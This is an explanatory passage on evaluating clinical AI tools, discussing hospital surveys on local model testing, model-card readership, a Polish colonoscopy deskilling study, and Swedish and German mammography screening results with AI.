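National surveys show that many US hospitals do some of their own checking of predictive models. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analysed 2,425 hospitals' answers to a 2023 survey. They found that 65% used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from the company that supplied their health record system. The source attributes later covered tools of this kind.

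Among the hospitals that used models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals were more likely to run these tests if they developed their own models, had high profit margins or belonged to a larger health system.

In a later report based on the 2024 survey, ONC found that 82% of hospitals using predictive AI evaluated it for accuracy, 74% evaluated it for bias and 79% monitored it after introduction. Some of the apparent improvement may come from the two reports counting partial evaluation differently. The improvement came before the source attributes became available in 2025, so they can't have caused it.

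These figures come from whoever filled in the survey for each hospital. A hospital could honestly report an evaluation if it had tested the model on thousands of its own patients or if it had checked only a few dozen cases. The surveys also don't show whether evaluators read anything like a model card, or whether they ever rejected a model as a result.

Testing a tool on local patients is better than reading about it, because performance can vary greatly between hospitals, as it did with the AI models for sepsis. A card that the developer wrote for all its customers can't show how well the tool will work at any one of them. A hospital that tests tools thoroughly may therefore have little need for the card's performance figures, though it would still want to know about the intended uses and training data. The card is more useful to a hospital that lacks the resources for such tests, but that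 hospital may also have fewer people with the time and training to interpret it.

### Low readership and the effect on readers

A summary that few people open can still influence the decisions of those who read it. Suppose a hospital has 500 doctors and an AI committee of eight people. The committee reads a tool's summary, notices that nobody has tested the tool at another hospital and decides not to buy it. A log would record that only eight of the 508 people, or under 2%, had opened the summary, but it would have affected the care of all 500 doctors' patients.

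Readership among clinicians matters more if the summary is meant to help them directly. In the GRASP trial, showing a table of grades on the screen raised the share of correct choices by about 34 percentage points. If only one clinician in 20 opened such a table at work, and it helped those readers just as much, the average improvement across all clinicians would be 1.7 points. An evaluation of all clinicians' choices would probably miss an effect that small. The table's content would be fine, so the remedy would be to make the table easier to find.

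The effect on clinicians who choose to open a summary might also be smaller than the trial suggests, because they may be the most careful clinicians, who would have chosen well without it. It might instead be larger if clinicians open summaries mainly when they are unsure. We can't tell which from logs alone.

The closest evidence comes from "infobuttons", links in health records that open reference material relevant to the patient. Cook, Teixeira and colleagues (2017) reviewed research on them in *Context-sensitive decision support (infobuttons) in electronic health records* and found that clinicians used them infrequently but usually found an answer when they did. Clinicians would probably open model cards even less often, because they have far fewer questions about how a predictive model was validated than about the diseases and drugs that infobuttons cover.

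A hospital group could get much better evidence at little cost. It could show a short summary beside each tool's output in half of its hospitals, chosen at random, and put the summary behind a link in the other half. It could then compare how often staff opened the full card, which tools the hospitals kept, and how clinicians responded to wrong alerts. ONC could have encouraged such a study during the two years the requirement was in force.

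### Colonoscopy after doctors became used to AI

Clinicians may use a tool every day for years after their hospital adopts it, whereas participants in a vignette experiment use one for perhaps an hour. With longer use, clinicians could learn to recognize when the tool is wrong. They could also become worse at working without it, which would matter if the software failed or they moved to a hospital that didn't have it.

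In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for such a loss of skill among 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight possible polyps on the video during a colonoscopy. The usual measure of performance is the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. After the AI was introduced, the date of the procedure determined whether doctors used it.

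| Period | AI used | Procedures | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

In procedures without AI, the detection rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patient differences, including age and sex. Doctors also couldn't have caused it by reserving AI for patients who seemed likely to have adenomas, because the date determined who got AI. The researchers suggest that regular use of AI may have made doctors less motivated and less focused when working without it.

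The main objection is that the study compares two periods that differed in more than the use of AI. The number of procedures rose 74%, from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested that the extra work could have tired the doctors and lowered their detection rate. The later period also fell in winter, during the pandemic, so the mix of patients may have been different.

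Results from procedures done with AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, down about three percentage points from before AI was introduced. If the only problem had been working without a familiar aid, doctors who still had it should have done at least as well as before. Fatigue or a change in patients could explain why detection was lower both with and without AI. But the three-point drop could also be due to chance, since a difference at least that large would occur about one time in six if nothing had changed.

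Doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies also probably didn't lose much of their skill in three months. A change in attention seems more plausible, since a doctor used to seeing a box around each polyp may search the screen less actively when there are no boxes. A doctor could presumably correct that habit much faster than regain lost skill.

The study could have separated the AI's effect from the effects of most of these other changes by comparing the four centres with similar ones that had no AI during the same months. If detection had also fallen by five points at those centres, the AI could account for only about one point of the fall. Without that comparison, the study is a good reason to monitor doctors' unaided performance but doesn't establish that AI reduced it.

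### A large mammography trial with better results

The strongest evidence of benefit in routine care comes from a Swedish randomised trial of AI in breast screening, which included about 106,000 women. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (January 2026). In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, AI gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest score, and one read the rest.

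| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The same share of women without cancer correctly got a normal result in both groups, so the extra detection did not come from a large increase in false alarms. Interim results had also shown that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

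Most of the difference in the share found at screening comes from the 76 extra cancers that radiologists found with AI. Only 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings, a 12% lower rate per woman screened, which could easily be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers would probably have appeared at a later screening, and a few might never have caused harm. The trial shows that the programme found more cancers with less work, but it has not yet shown that fewer women will die.

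This doesn't contradict the Polish result, because the Swedish researchers measured how well screening worked with AI, while the Polish researchers mainly studied how well doctors worked without it. A tool could improve results while it is in use and still weaken its users' skills.

Budzyń and colleagues' results raise the possibility that doctors in the control groups of AI trials do worse than they would have done if they had never used AI, which could make the AI tool look better by comparison. This could have happened in the Swedish trial, where the same radiologists probably read mammograms for both groups. There is no direct evidence that it did, and the Polish study is too uncertain to justify assuming it.

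### Good programmes and poor individual reliance

The Swedish result reflects the whole programme, including the AI's scores and marks, the number of readers and the radiologists' judgement. It therefore doesn't show that each radiologist relied on the AI appropriately. A programme could improve even if its readers relied on the AI too much. Suppose, for example, that 100 women have cancer, and the AI flags 85 of them and misses 15.

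| How radiologists work | Found among the 85 flagged | Found among the 15 missed by AI | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 68 | 6 | 74 |
| With AI, trusting it too much | 80 | 1 | 81 |
| With AI, still checking carefully | 80 | 6 | 86 |

Radiologists who trust the AI too much find seven more cancers in total than they would without it, about the same improvement as in the trial. But they also overlook five cancers that they would have found on their own, and that more careful checking could have found. A researcher who saw only the totals, 74 without the AI and 81 with it, could not detect this over-reliance or the missed cancers.

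The number of cancers that appeared between screenings fell slightly, which is some evidence that radiologists did not miss many more cancers because the AI had not flagged them. If they had, the number should have risen. But it is a net figure, so cancers that the AI helped to catch could have offset others that it caused radiologists to miss.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers the records of 463,094 women screened at 12 sites in Germany's screening programme, where radiologists could choose whether to use an AI system. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. Women were not randomly assigned, so the researchers had to adjust for differences between the groups.

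The system displayed an alert prompting radiologists to look again at 3,959 mammograms that they had judged normal but the AI had classified as highly suspicious. Radiologists accepted the alert in 1,077 cases (27%), and 204 of those women turned out to have breast cancer.

The radiologists rejected nearly three quarters of the AI's alerts, so they clearly did not follow it automatically. Some of those rejections could have been under-reliance, but many of the women presumably had no further tests, so the screening records can't show how often the radiologists were right to reject an alert. The alerts also help only with cancers that the AI detects. If the AI wrongly labelled a mammogram normal and the radiologist then looked at it less carefully, no alert would appear, and the cancer might not be found until the woman developed symptoms or returned for her next screening.
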